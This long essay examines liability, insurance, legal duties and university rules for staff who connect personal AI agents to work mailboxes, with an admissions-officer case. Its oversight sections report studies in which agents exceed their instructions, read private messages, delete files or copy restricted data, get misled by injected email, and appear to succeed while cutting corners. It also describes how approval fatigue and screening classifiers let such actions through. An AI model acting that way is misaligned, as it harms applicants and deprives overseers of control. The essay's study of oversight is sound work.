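The officer also took on obligations by accepting those terms. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* from UW-Eau Claire, a public university in Wisconsin, states that click-through agreements are contracts and gives the terms for Claude and Google's AI services as examples. People who accept them "without delegated signature authority may face personal consequences", including responsibility for complying with the terms.

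Universities usually allow only certain officials to sign contracts for them. An admissions officer who clicks "I agree" is not normally one of them, so the contract is probably between the officer and the supplier. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users promise that they have all the rights and permissions needed to provide their input. An officer who connects a folder of 400 applications under those terms has in effect personally promised that they were allowed to hand them over.

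A supplier is unlikely to sue a customer who pays $20 a month over a broken promise. It is more likely to use the breach as a defence if somebody sues it. The officer may also have some protection, because Wisconsin pays judgments against public employees for acts within the scope of their employment. It is debatable whether accepting a contract without authority falls within that scope.

UW-Eau Claire's purchasing and technology offices check that an AI product's licence allows a public institution to use it legally. They also require a risk assessment for any AI technology that will handle university data. An employee who signs up alone skips both checks, even when the product is free.

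### Whether insurance pays

A cyber insurance policy typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying people and defending claims. It usually covers staff mistakes, so the officer's failure to ask permission should not by itself defeat a claim. But policies vary widely, and many don't mention AI, so the result depends on wording that insurers wrote for other kinds of accident.

Some policies define a computer system to include an outside company's systems only if that company operates them for the insured under a written contract. The university has no contract with the officer's supplier. If an attacker takes the applicants' files from the supplier's servers, the insurer could argue that the breach happened on a system the policy does not cover. The university would point to the separate cover that many policies give for private information the insured is responsible for, and might win.

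Insurance cover can also depend on what the university told the insurer beforehand. International Control Services, an American manufacturer, stated in its application to the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had not used it on all the systems it should have. Travelers sued in 2022, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A university takes a similar risk if it tells its insurer that it reviews every AI tool its staff use but has never checked.

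The false accusation in the email to the school is more likely to fall under general liability insurance, which often covers libel. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. An institution whose insurer has adopted one could be covered for the leak but not the libel. Its broker should be able to say which exclusions its policy contains.

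### What IBM's figures show

IBM's annual breach study, carried out by the Ponemon Institute, estimates the cost of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) drew on 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. One in five of them reported a breach due to shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Personal information was compromised in 65% of shadow AI incidents, compared with 53% of all breaches.

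The 2026 figures are higher. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) both report that 43% of the sample had incidents involving shadow AI. Breaches of this kind cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million, according to *Policy without control*, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). More than one in five organisations with such incidents paid a regulatory fine, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

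The $400,000 gap between $5.39 million and $4.99 million doesn't show that the problem has shrunk from the 2025 figure of $670,000. The 2025 figure is the difference between heavy users of shadow AI and light users or non-users, while the $400,000 gap is the difference between shadow AI breaches and all breaches.

Neither figure shows that unapproved AI caused the extra cost. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use probably has other security problems, and large organisations may have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches. ComplexDiscovery also points out that Ponemon picks a different sample each year by judgement rather than at random, and extrapolates costs instead of taking them from financial records. The jump from 20% to 43% therefore doesn't mean that incidents doubled at any particular workplace. (IBM also sells security products that the findings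 favour.)

An admissions office can't use a study of only breached organisations to estimate how likely a breach is when an officer connects an agent. Shadow AI also includes ordinary chatbots, so findings about it aren't specific to agents.

### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists of law ask who *should* pay for a loss, as well as who can be made to pay under existing law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the least cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

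In an example with invented numbers, a university has 1,000 staff, whose personal agents cause ten leaks a year at $30,000 each. An administrator can require approval for every new app. Handling the requests takes 200 hours at $60 an hour, or $12,000, and delays and refusals cost the staff another $20,000 in lost time. This stops nine leaks out of ten. Alternatively, each staff member can spend two hours a year, at $40 an hour, checking their own agent's permissions. This stops half of the leaks, because people overlook things and some don't understand the settings.

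| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Loss from remaining leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Each user checks | $80,000 | $150,000 | $230,000 |
| Administrator approves apps | $32,000 | $30,000 | $62,000 |
| Both | $112,000 | $15,000 | $127,000 |

The administrator's setting is clearly the best choice. Adding the users' checks would cost $80,000 to save another $15,000.

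If the users have to pay for the leaks, each faces an average loss of $300 a year and can halve it with $80 worth of checking, so each checks. The university saves nothing by changing the setting, so it may well leave it alone. Although everyone has acted reasonably, the total is $230,000 instead of $62,000. If the university pays for the leaks, it has good reason to spend the $32,000. This is the best economic argument against policies that put all responsibility on the user.

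By the same reasoning, the supplier should sometimes bear the loss. Only the maker of Grok Bot can give each bot separate sign-ins, and doing so once would protect every customer. But a supplier whose liability is capped at $100 bears hardly any of the loss if it does nothing. It may still act to protect its reputation, but only if customers hear about the problem.

The result depends a lot on how much staff time the setting wastes. Suppose the administrator refuses almost every request, and 150 people each lose an hour a week that an agent would have saved them. Over 45 weeks at $40 an hour, that is $270,000. The one remaining leak brings the university's total back to $300,000, before the administrator's pay. A blanket ban can therefore be as wasteful as doing nothing, and people who find agents useful are right to want this cost counted.

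Calabresi's argument is also about reducing the total cost of accidents, not about fairness. Under it, a university would pay for an officer's recklessness if the university could have prevented it more cheaply. Courts don't apply this test directly in these cases, though the German rule on poor organisation tends to lead to similar results.

Placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider works worst when an officer hides the agent. If the administrator blocks the connection and the officer copies the 400 files to a private laptop instead, the officer becomes the cheapest cost avoider, because they could prevent the leak at no cost by not copying the files, whereas the university would have to search for the copies. Yet liability for the full €80,000 may not deter the officer much more than a smaller sum would, because they couldn't pay it and don't expect to be caught. The prospect of dismissal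 is probably a stronger deterrent, but only if the university has some chance of finding the agent.

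## What the person who decides must still do

The university employs the officer to decide on applications, or to help decide on them, and that remains the officer's job after connecting an agent, whoever is liable for a mistake. An agent can do much of the work around a decision, such as collecting documents, checking that none are missing, summarising them and drafting the letter. Making the decision means choosing the outcome for reasons one can defend afterwards, and often only a particular person or committee may do that.

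If an officer reads 60 applications, decides to refuse them and asks the agent to write the letters, the agent has only prepared the letters. If the agent picks the 60 to refuse and the officer clicks "approve" on each, the agent has done most of the deciding. The applicants receive the same letters either way, so it is hard to tell from outside who decided.

Courts dealt with this problem long before AI, because senior officials have always relied on assistants. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had to consider how a land grant would affect a mining company, but the department's summary left out important information the company had provided. The High Court accepted that ministers can't read every paper and may rely on summaries. But it set the decision aside because a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits an important fact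 has not considered that fact.

An officer who decides from an agent's summary takes the same risk. An applicant may have explained on the last page of an attachment that their grades fell while they were in hospital. If the summary gives only the grades, the officer has not considered the explanation, however carefully they read the summary. The duty to consider the material comes from public law and binds public bodies. A manager in a private firm who picks a supplier without reading the bids may breach only their employment contract.

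### Limiting what the agent can reach

Before the agent reads anything, the officer also has a duty to limit the personal data it can access. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, the university may use only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, and its staff must work within that limit. An officer who wants reminders about missing transcripts could give the agent a list of names and outstanding documents without giving it access to the files. If a product can only be given access to the whole mailbox, the officer may have to do without that product. Where no such law applies, the duty usually comes from the employer's rules.

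A work mailbox also contains information that other people shared in confidence. A teacher may have written frankly about an applicant on the understanding that only admissions staff would read the letter. English law can protect such a confidence even without a contract, and the officer can't waive that protection on the teacher's behalf.

American lawyers have more detailed guidance. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association concluded that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put information about the client's case into a generative AI tool that learns from its input, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers must also understand the tool reasonably well and check its output as closely as the task demands. The opinion is advisory, because it interprets the Association's model rules and each state adopts its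 own binding version. A lawyer who connects an agent to a mailbox exposes every client's messages. If the supplier trains its models on them, the lawyer would need consent from all of those clients beforehand.

In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The NIH treats uploading any part of an application to an online AI tool as a breach of the confidentiality that reviewers promise. If a professor on a review panel saves a proposal in a folder that an agent reads, the text may reach the agent's supplier even if the professor never asks the agent about it. The professor therefore has to keep the agent out of that folder.

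### Using one's own judgement

Someone who holds a power to decide usually can't pass it to someone else without permission. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board in London had let the port manager suspend dockers. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because the board had no authority to delegate that power. An admissions officer probably has no more freedom to pass a decision to software than the board had to pass one to a manager. In some universities the officer has no power to refuse applicants, because an academic selector decides.

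In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR also gives applicants the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. European guidelines from 2018 list university admissions among the decisions that can have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contract and consent, these include the right to have a human step in, to put their own case and to contest the decision.

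Under the guidelines, the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. If an institution only adds someone who clicks to approve everything, the decision still counts as "solely" automated.

The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores automatically, and lenders used them to decide whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A university could point out that SCHUFA was a separate company from the lenders and that the Court wanted to close a legal gap between them. But an officer who follows an agent's ranking without opening the files also draws on it very strongly.

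Article 22 still applies in its current form, but it may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped that change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position in October, but that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

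The UK has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A university in Leeds could therefore lawfully automate many refusals, but it can't provide the required safeguards for an agent it doesn't know its staff are using.

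### The letter in Pintarich

An Australian court has held that a letter may not be a decision if nobody thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a taxpayer a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and explained that nobody had decided to waive it. An official had typed details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not seen the finished letter before it went out.

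The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and that here there was only the expression. The dissenting judge, Kerr, thought that this view of decisions was becoming outdated as governments automated more of their work, and that people should be able to rely on what officials send them. The High Court refused permission to appeal. Some Australian statutes, such as those on migration and social security, avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own.

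The result seems harsh on Pintarich, because the tax office was not held to its own letter. In admissions, the same reasoning could help the applicant. If an Australian public university sent a refusal letter that nobody had considered, the applicant could argue that the university has not yet decided and still has to. However, an officer who glances at a letter and clicks "approve" has done more than the tax official did, and a court might find that the officer made a decision, though badly.

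### Reasons, records, disclosure and mistakes

The duty to give reasons varies widely between countries. People who apply through Parcoursup, France's national admissions platform, can ask a university for its criteria and the educational reasons for refusing them. English law has no general duty to give reasons, and in 1994 the High Court held that a funding council did not have to explain a purely academic judgement. Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this entitles them to an understandable explanation of how the system actually used their data.

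An agent makes it easy to write reasons for a decision without helping the officer form any. It can write a courteous paragraph about "the strength of the field" for any applicant it has ranked low. If the officer had no reasons for the decision when they clicked, that paragraph is a guess at what someone might have thought.

The officer must also keep the record where the university can find it. In the EU and the UK, the university has to be able to show that it handled applicants' data lawfully, and applicants can ask for copies of their data. If the ranking is in the officer's private account, the university may unknowingly send an applicant an incomplete answer. Freedom of information laws can cover private accounts too. The California Supreme Court ruled in *City of San Jose v Superior Court* (2017) that messages about public business can be public records even when they are in an employee's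 personal account. An officer who deletes the agent's history to tidy up may therefore destroy a record that the public has a right to see.

The duty to disclose an agent's part in a decision is limited. The GDPR requires the university to tell applicants about solely automated decisions, but the university doesn't have to tell them that software sorted their attachments. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks, and sometimes even if the client doesn't, for instance when the AI's output will influence an important decision in the case.

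Reporting errors is a legal duty for some people and a workplace rule for most. The Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material mistake. For an admissions officer, the duty usually comes from the contract or the university's policies. The university also needs the officer's report to meet its own deadline for notifying others of a data breach. If the agent tells an applicant that the deadline is 31 January when it is 15 January, the officer should correct the date with that applicant and also tell a manager, because the agent may have given other applicants the same wrong date.

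### What three universities require of users

Universities have begun to turn these duties into instructions for staff. Of the three sets of guidance examined here, the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, has the strictest rules for users. Staff should treat an agent's actions as their own, give it only the access the task requires and remove that access afterwards. They should review its work before, during and after the task. A person must review high-impact actions, including messages to outsiders and changes to data, before the agent takes them. The guidance also includes a checklist, under which staff should consider what could go wrong if the agent misunderstands and have a plan ready.

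The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* prohibits autonomous decisions about humans and requires users to supervise the agent and review any output that could affect someone. Its stated reason is that AI systems "cannot be held accountable for actions taken".

The University of Kansas puts more of the burden on departments. Its *AI Agents*, dated June 2026, lists advising, admissions, grading, human resources, finance and the handling of restricted or confidential data as official work in which using agents "presents significant institutional risk". It does not forbid such use, but a unit considering it should choose the agent's sources carefully and complete a documented review first. Individual users have to watch their agents closely, which is hard when an agent runs overnight, and stop them at once if they open unexpected sites, handle sensitive data or start making unintended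 changes.

The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* is subtitled "Agentic AI Risks and User Responsibilities" but mostly describes the security team's responsibilities. That team reviews how a supplier will use the university's data and repeats the review when the use or the product changes significantly. This is sensible, since users can't inspect a new model version. But the review only works if the university knows about the supplier, and the document gives very little guidance to an officer with a private subscription.

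Vermont's and Kansas's rules both rely heavily on a person to watch and review, so their value depends on how well people do that.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

The largest figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

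The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people answer so many requests that they stop reading them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own work may do better. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by a lack of interest in the project, since the testers presumably cared no more about it at the start.

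Some users tire of approval requests and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

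For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If the officer has approved 50 refusals, the agent should not take that as permission to send the next one by itself.

Office workers and the general public do better than Anthropic's testers, but still not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven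 actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the simulated day, or about eight seconds per action.

Another group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went too far. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison, and nobody's real messages were at risk. The result is still some evidence that "ask me first" is not a safe setting.

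A request often doesn't contain enough information for the reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The same could happen in an admissions office with a shortlist for interviewers that contains applicants' medical details.

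Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe, using four different displays.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
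| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help, but the difference between the last two displays could be chance, because only 20 people used each one. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. A better display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped participants find errors faster and feel surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

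These experiments test whether people notice a forbidden action. Admissions also requires judgement about people, and the closest evidence on that comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each person completed four scenarios, with four minutes in each to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and memberships signalled each candidate's race. One scenario had no AI recommendations, one had neutral recommendations, and two had recommendations from a simulated AI with a built-in racial preference.

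Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, this happened even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The most extreme bias in the experiment was deliberately unrealistic, and the participants were not making real hires. But they had an average of 48 seconds per résumé and did not have 400 files to get through, and most still followed the AI. Seeing an agent's ranking first makes it much harder for a reviewer to form an independent opinion.

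### When the agent chooses what to ask about

Asking people for approval less often can reduce fatigue, and some products do this by letting the agent decide which actions need approval. Wharton considers this insufficient oversight unless somebody has expressly accepted the risk to the data and systems involved.

An agent is least likely to ask about the mistakes it doesn't recognise. If it misreads an applicant's grade, it has no reason to ask about the refusal that follows. If it is misled by a stranger's email saying that the university wants the files forwarded, it will treat forwarding them as part of the job. The officer sees only the cases the agent was unsure about, and may assume the rest are fine because it didn't ask about them.

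Anthropic's auto mode avoids some of this by sending each action to a second program, which blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, far more than the humans did. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It may well protect files from obvious damage better than a tired human does. But a program that screens for dangerous commands does not check whether an applicant deserved a place, and it would probably not block an ordinary rejection sent to the right address.

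People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 48 people, found that agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. Participants' ability to correct such actions once they appeared did not improve to the same extent. Experience may also help. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

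An officer would therefore probably catch more by studying the agent's ranking criteria beforehand than by clicking through the letters afterwards. The officer would still need to read the files, because an agent with good criteria can overlook a hospital letter.

### Sixty refusals in ten minutes

Suppose the officer in Dublin asks the agent to rank the 400 applicants and draft refusals for the bottom 60. The agent puts the drafts in a queue, and the officer approves all 60 in ten minutes. That is ten seconds per applicant, less than the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically spent on a short description.

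| Duty | What happened | Did the officer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | It could read all 400 files and the mailbox | Only if the ranking needed all of that, which is doubtful |
| Keep confidences | Teachers' references went to a supplier that has no contract with the university | No |
| Read the material | The officer saw the letters but not the applications | No |
| Use judgement | The officer accepted the agent's choice every time | Almost certainly not |
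| Give reasons | The agent wrote reasons that the officer had not formed | Only on paper |
| Keep the record | The letters are in the work mailbox, but the ranking is in a private account | Partly |
| Disclose the agent's part | The letters do not mention it | No, if the refusals count as solely automated |
| Report errors | Nobody has found one yet | Too early to tell |

The officer had the power to reject any draft, and that counts for something. But Social Science Research Council material on overseeing agents, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists control as only one of four things that effective oversight requires. The others are knowing what the system can do, seeing enough of what it has done, and intervening in time. The officer could see hardly anything of how the agent had chosen the 60. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, adds that agents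 can appear to succeed while losing important information or cutting corners, and that smoother systems make this harder to notice. The officer would have little reason to suspect a problem in 60 polite, correctly addressed letters.

A log of approval times can't prove that the officer decided badly, although without any notes it would look very bad. If the officer had read the 60 files during the week, decided on each and noted why, ten minutes would be plenty to check that the letters matched the notes. The officer would have met the duties to read, to judge and to have reasons, and Article 22 would not apply. However, the officer would still have given the references to an outside supplier.

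Doing it properly takes longer, but the agent can still help. Suppose 45 of the 60 applications lack a grade the course requires and the other 15 require judgement. The officer could check the grade in each of the 45 files in about 20 seconds, or 15 minutes in all. Reading the other 15 applications for ten minutes each would take two and a half hours. If the university's policy allows for illness or other special circumstances, someone must also check the 45 files for these, because a missing grade is then not enough to decide an application.

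Once the university finds out, it should tell the 60 refused applicants that it is looking at their applications again, and have someone with the power to decide read them without seeing the agent's ranking. It needs to do both before the remaining places are filled. It would be unwise to defend the refusals on the ground that a member of staff approved each one.

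## Written rules for agents that nobody deployed

The officer who approved 60 refusals in ten minutes might never have connected the agent if a rule had clearly prohibited it. Many institutions have rules on AI, but a common kind applies only when the institution buys or deploys a system. A department proposes a product, the purchasing office checks the contract, the security team reviews the risks, and staff receive conditions of use. None of this happens when an officer pays for an agent with their own money. They could read the whole policy and honestly conclude that it was meant for the purchasing office.

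A rule can cover an agent that staff connect themselves if it depends on something other than a purchase, such as the device, the account, the class of data, the connection method or the kind of action. Institutions have tried all of these, but none is enough on its own to cover every case.

### Bans on devices

The University of Helsinki (2026) has banned OpenClaw and similar personal agents from its centrally managed devices since 7 May. It gives IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot as examples of similar agents, because an open-source project can change its name and reappear in new versions. The university had already found OpenClaw on some of its devices. It knew of no damage but judged the risk too high to accept.

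People doing AI research can ask a dean for permission to use an agent. They must run it in an isolated environment, give it dedicated accounts with limited rights, and let it handle only open or synthetic data. These are good conditions because even an agent that goes badly wrong has no confidential data to leak. An admissions office can't meet the data condition, since it has to work with real applicants' information.

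The ban's wording doesn't cover a hosted agent connected to a mailbox. An officer who sets up Muse on their own phone puts nothing on a university device, and Muse then reads the mail while running on Meta's computers. If the officer clicked "connect" on a university laptop, the university could argue that they had used the agent there. But the heading of its notice describes a ban on installing an application, and the officer would have installed nothing.

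Colorado State University also bans OpenClaw from the devices it owns or manages. According to Claw Times, which quotes the university's advisory, staff and students also must not use it to "access, process, or store university-related information", which would cover use on a private laptop. The university says anyone who has connected it to a university account should revoke its permissions immediately, and recommends checking sent mail, cloud storage and calendars for anything the agent did unexpectedly. Researchers can apply for an exception by documenting their purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the safeguards and how long they need it.

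As Claw Times describes it, Colorado State's ban covers only OpenClaw, but it applies on any device. Helsinki bans many products, but only on its own devices, so an officer with Muse on a private phone would break neither rule.

In March, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) told users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network, and not to use agentic tools to process any personal data. The second rule would cover an agent that processed the 400 applications, wherever it ran, because they are full of personal data. Taken literally, it also forbids connecting an agent to almost any mailbox, since even routine messages contain somebody's name. It doesn't cover confidential material that isn't about anyone, such as next year's exam questions.

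Companies have written similar rules. In February 2026 the South Korean internet company Kakao restricted OpenClaw on its network and work devices. *WIRED* reported that month that an executive at Meta had told a team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. (Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, in September.)

Governments have also started by addressing what staff install on office devices. Reuters reported on 11 March that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises had warned staff not to install OpenClaw on them. Several local governments were promoting the software at the time, so officials there could have received conflicting messages.

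Texas state agencies and public universities must keep TikTok and other listed products off their devices, according to UNT System's *Prohibited Technologies and Covered Applications*. Employees also may not do state business on a personal device that has one of those products installed. A state could apply the same wording to agents, but it would have to keep adding new agents to the list, and a person can use a hosted agent without installing anything.

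### Rules about accounts and data

Southern Methodist University, in Dallas, sorts its data into public, private and restricted. SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data* sets out which tools may handle each class. These are some of the entries:

| Tool | Public | Private | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a university login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, with a university login | Yes | Yes | No |
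| Claude, Claude Cowork, Gemini, Grok | Yes | No | No |
| Any tool not on the list | Yes | No | No |
| OpenClaw | No | No | No |

The most useful row covers tools that aren't on the list. SMU's staff may use a newly launched agent only with public data, even if nobody at SMU has heard of it. A list of banned products, by contrast, lets staff use each new product until somebody adds it.

SMU's approvals also depend on the account. Its approval of ChatGPT covers only the edition that the university provides, not one that staff buy themselves. An officer's dot on a personal Plus plan is therefore allowed to handle only public data, although the table lists "ChatGPT" as suitable for private data. Approval of a product also doesn't cover all its features and connections, so a dot inside the university's own workspace may still need separate approval.

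A rule that covers only university accounts is easy to get around, often by accident. If an officer forwards work mail to a private mailbox and connects an agent there, the agent never uses a university account. A rule about institutional data still applies, because the mail is institutional data wherever it is stored.

Data classes are easier to apply to single files than to mailboxes. An admissions mailbox may hold a public newsletter, a teacher's confidential reference and a letter from a hospital, and an agent with permission to read mail can read all of them. The officer would have to classify the whole mailbox by the most sensitive message it holds or might later receive. SMU tells staff to ask before connecting anything they are unsure about, which in practice should mean asking about every mailbox.

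Wharton proposes a table specifically for agents. It splits "moderate" data in two, separating data that identifies people or falls under FERPA, the American law on student records, from the rest.

| Type of agent | Low | Moderate | Moderate, personal or student data | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected by Penn | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
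| Protected by Penn and keeping no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

An officer's private subscription belongs in the top row, even if the supplier promises not to train models on customers' data. Wharton calls for a contract and a risk review before an agent handles anything above low-risk data.

The two lower rows differ in that one kind of agent keeps copies. If a university deletes an applicant's file from its own system, any copy in that agent's history remains. Wharton might relax this prohibition if it turns out that Penn doesn't have to erase people's data on request. A university in Dublin couldn't, because the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances.

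### Rules about routes and actions

Wharton also suggests a rule that agents may connect to Penn's systems only through routes intended and documented for agents, never through a session that a person has opened with PennKey, the university's single login. A user who broke the rule would, at a minimum, lose access to the system concerned until they had corrected the violation.

Device and data rules don't make agents distinguishable in the university's log, where actions by an agent in a signed-in browser look the same as the officer's own. If agents have to use a separate access route, the log can record them separately.

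The wording leaves a gap, though, because an officer could reasonably argue that the mail provider's consent screen is a documented way to connect outside applications. Wharton's second version closes this gap by barring agents from any Penn system that isn't declared to support them. Neither version does much about an agent that works on a synchronised copy of a folder, because Wharton's guidelines don't cover agents that stay on one machine and use only one system.

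Wharton would prefer the ban on using PennKey sessions to be university policy, because people all over Penn have a PennKey. It also suggests that the policy refer to separate guidelines, which staff can update without reopening the policy. This is sensible because a product like Grok Bot can change several times a day, faster than universities usually revise policy.

A rule can also restrict what an agent does, whatever device or route it uses. The University of Vermont's requirement that a person review messages to outsiders would have caught the false accusation of forgery and the promised place. It would do less to control what an agent reads, because the agent's supplier may already have the hospital letter by the time the agent tries to send something. The officer in the original example might also have thought that a post to their own private channel wasn't a message to an outsider.

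### Users who answer for tools they cannot judge

Wharton holds users accountable for their agents but considers it "not reasonable" to expect a typical user, even after training, to work out which controls are adequate across different systems. It warns that an uninformed user can make a series of reasonable decisions and still expose university data.

These positions are compatible if users answer for following clear instructions, and the institution answers for the instructions being right. A hospital cleaner can be at fault for opening a door marked "no entry" without knowing how much radiation is behind it. Wharton has something like this in mind when it proposes a "virtuous path", an approved way of working that the university documents, teaches and reviews every quarter or year. It also gives users a test they can actually apply. If they didn't log in to the AI system with PennKey,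 they shouldn't use it with university resources. (Passing this test isn't enough, because some systems behind PennKey may still not be approved.)

But that only works once the path exists. Wharton believes that agents are probably already reaching its systems, that it can't reliably detect them, and that users have had no required training. If it disciplined an officer for connecting an agent under those conditions, it would be punishing them for misjudging something it thinks they couldn't have judged.

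Some advice puts the burden on staff. Kropp, in *AI Use Without Institutional Guidelines*, tells university employees that until rules exist, "you are the guardrail". Kropp's main suggestion is not to paste anything that isn't public, which is good advice for chatbots but doesn't help much with an agent that can read work mail and files without anyone pasting them.

### Bans, approved alternatives and amnesties

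Staff can't follow a rule they haven't heard of. In January, EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology, published a survey called *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (2026). It drew 1,960 responses, according to The EDU Ledger's *Higher Ed Staff Embrace AI for Daily Work Despite Policy Gaps*. Of the respondents, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but only 54% knew of any policies or guidelines on doing so.

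Some of the other 46% may work at institutions with no policy. Either way, they had no rule in mind when they used the tools. People who handle sensitive records weren't better informed. CUPA-HR's *AI Adoption and Attitudes in Higher Ed HR* found that most of the 349 respondents who worked in human resources were unaware of AI guidelines.

The survey covers AI tools in general, so it can't show how many people would obey a ban on agents. Many employees in the 2025 global study admitted breaking their organisation's AI policies, which is a bad sign for compliance. Still, an institution can write a ban quickly, staff can understand it easily, and they know they don't have permission before they reach a consent screen. For software like OpenClaw, which can take over a whole laptop, a ban on work machines seems plainly right while safer products exist.

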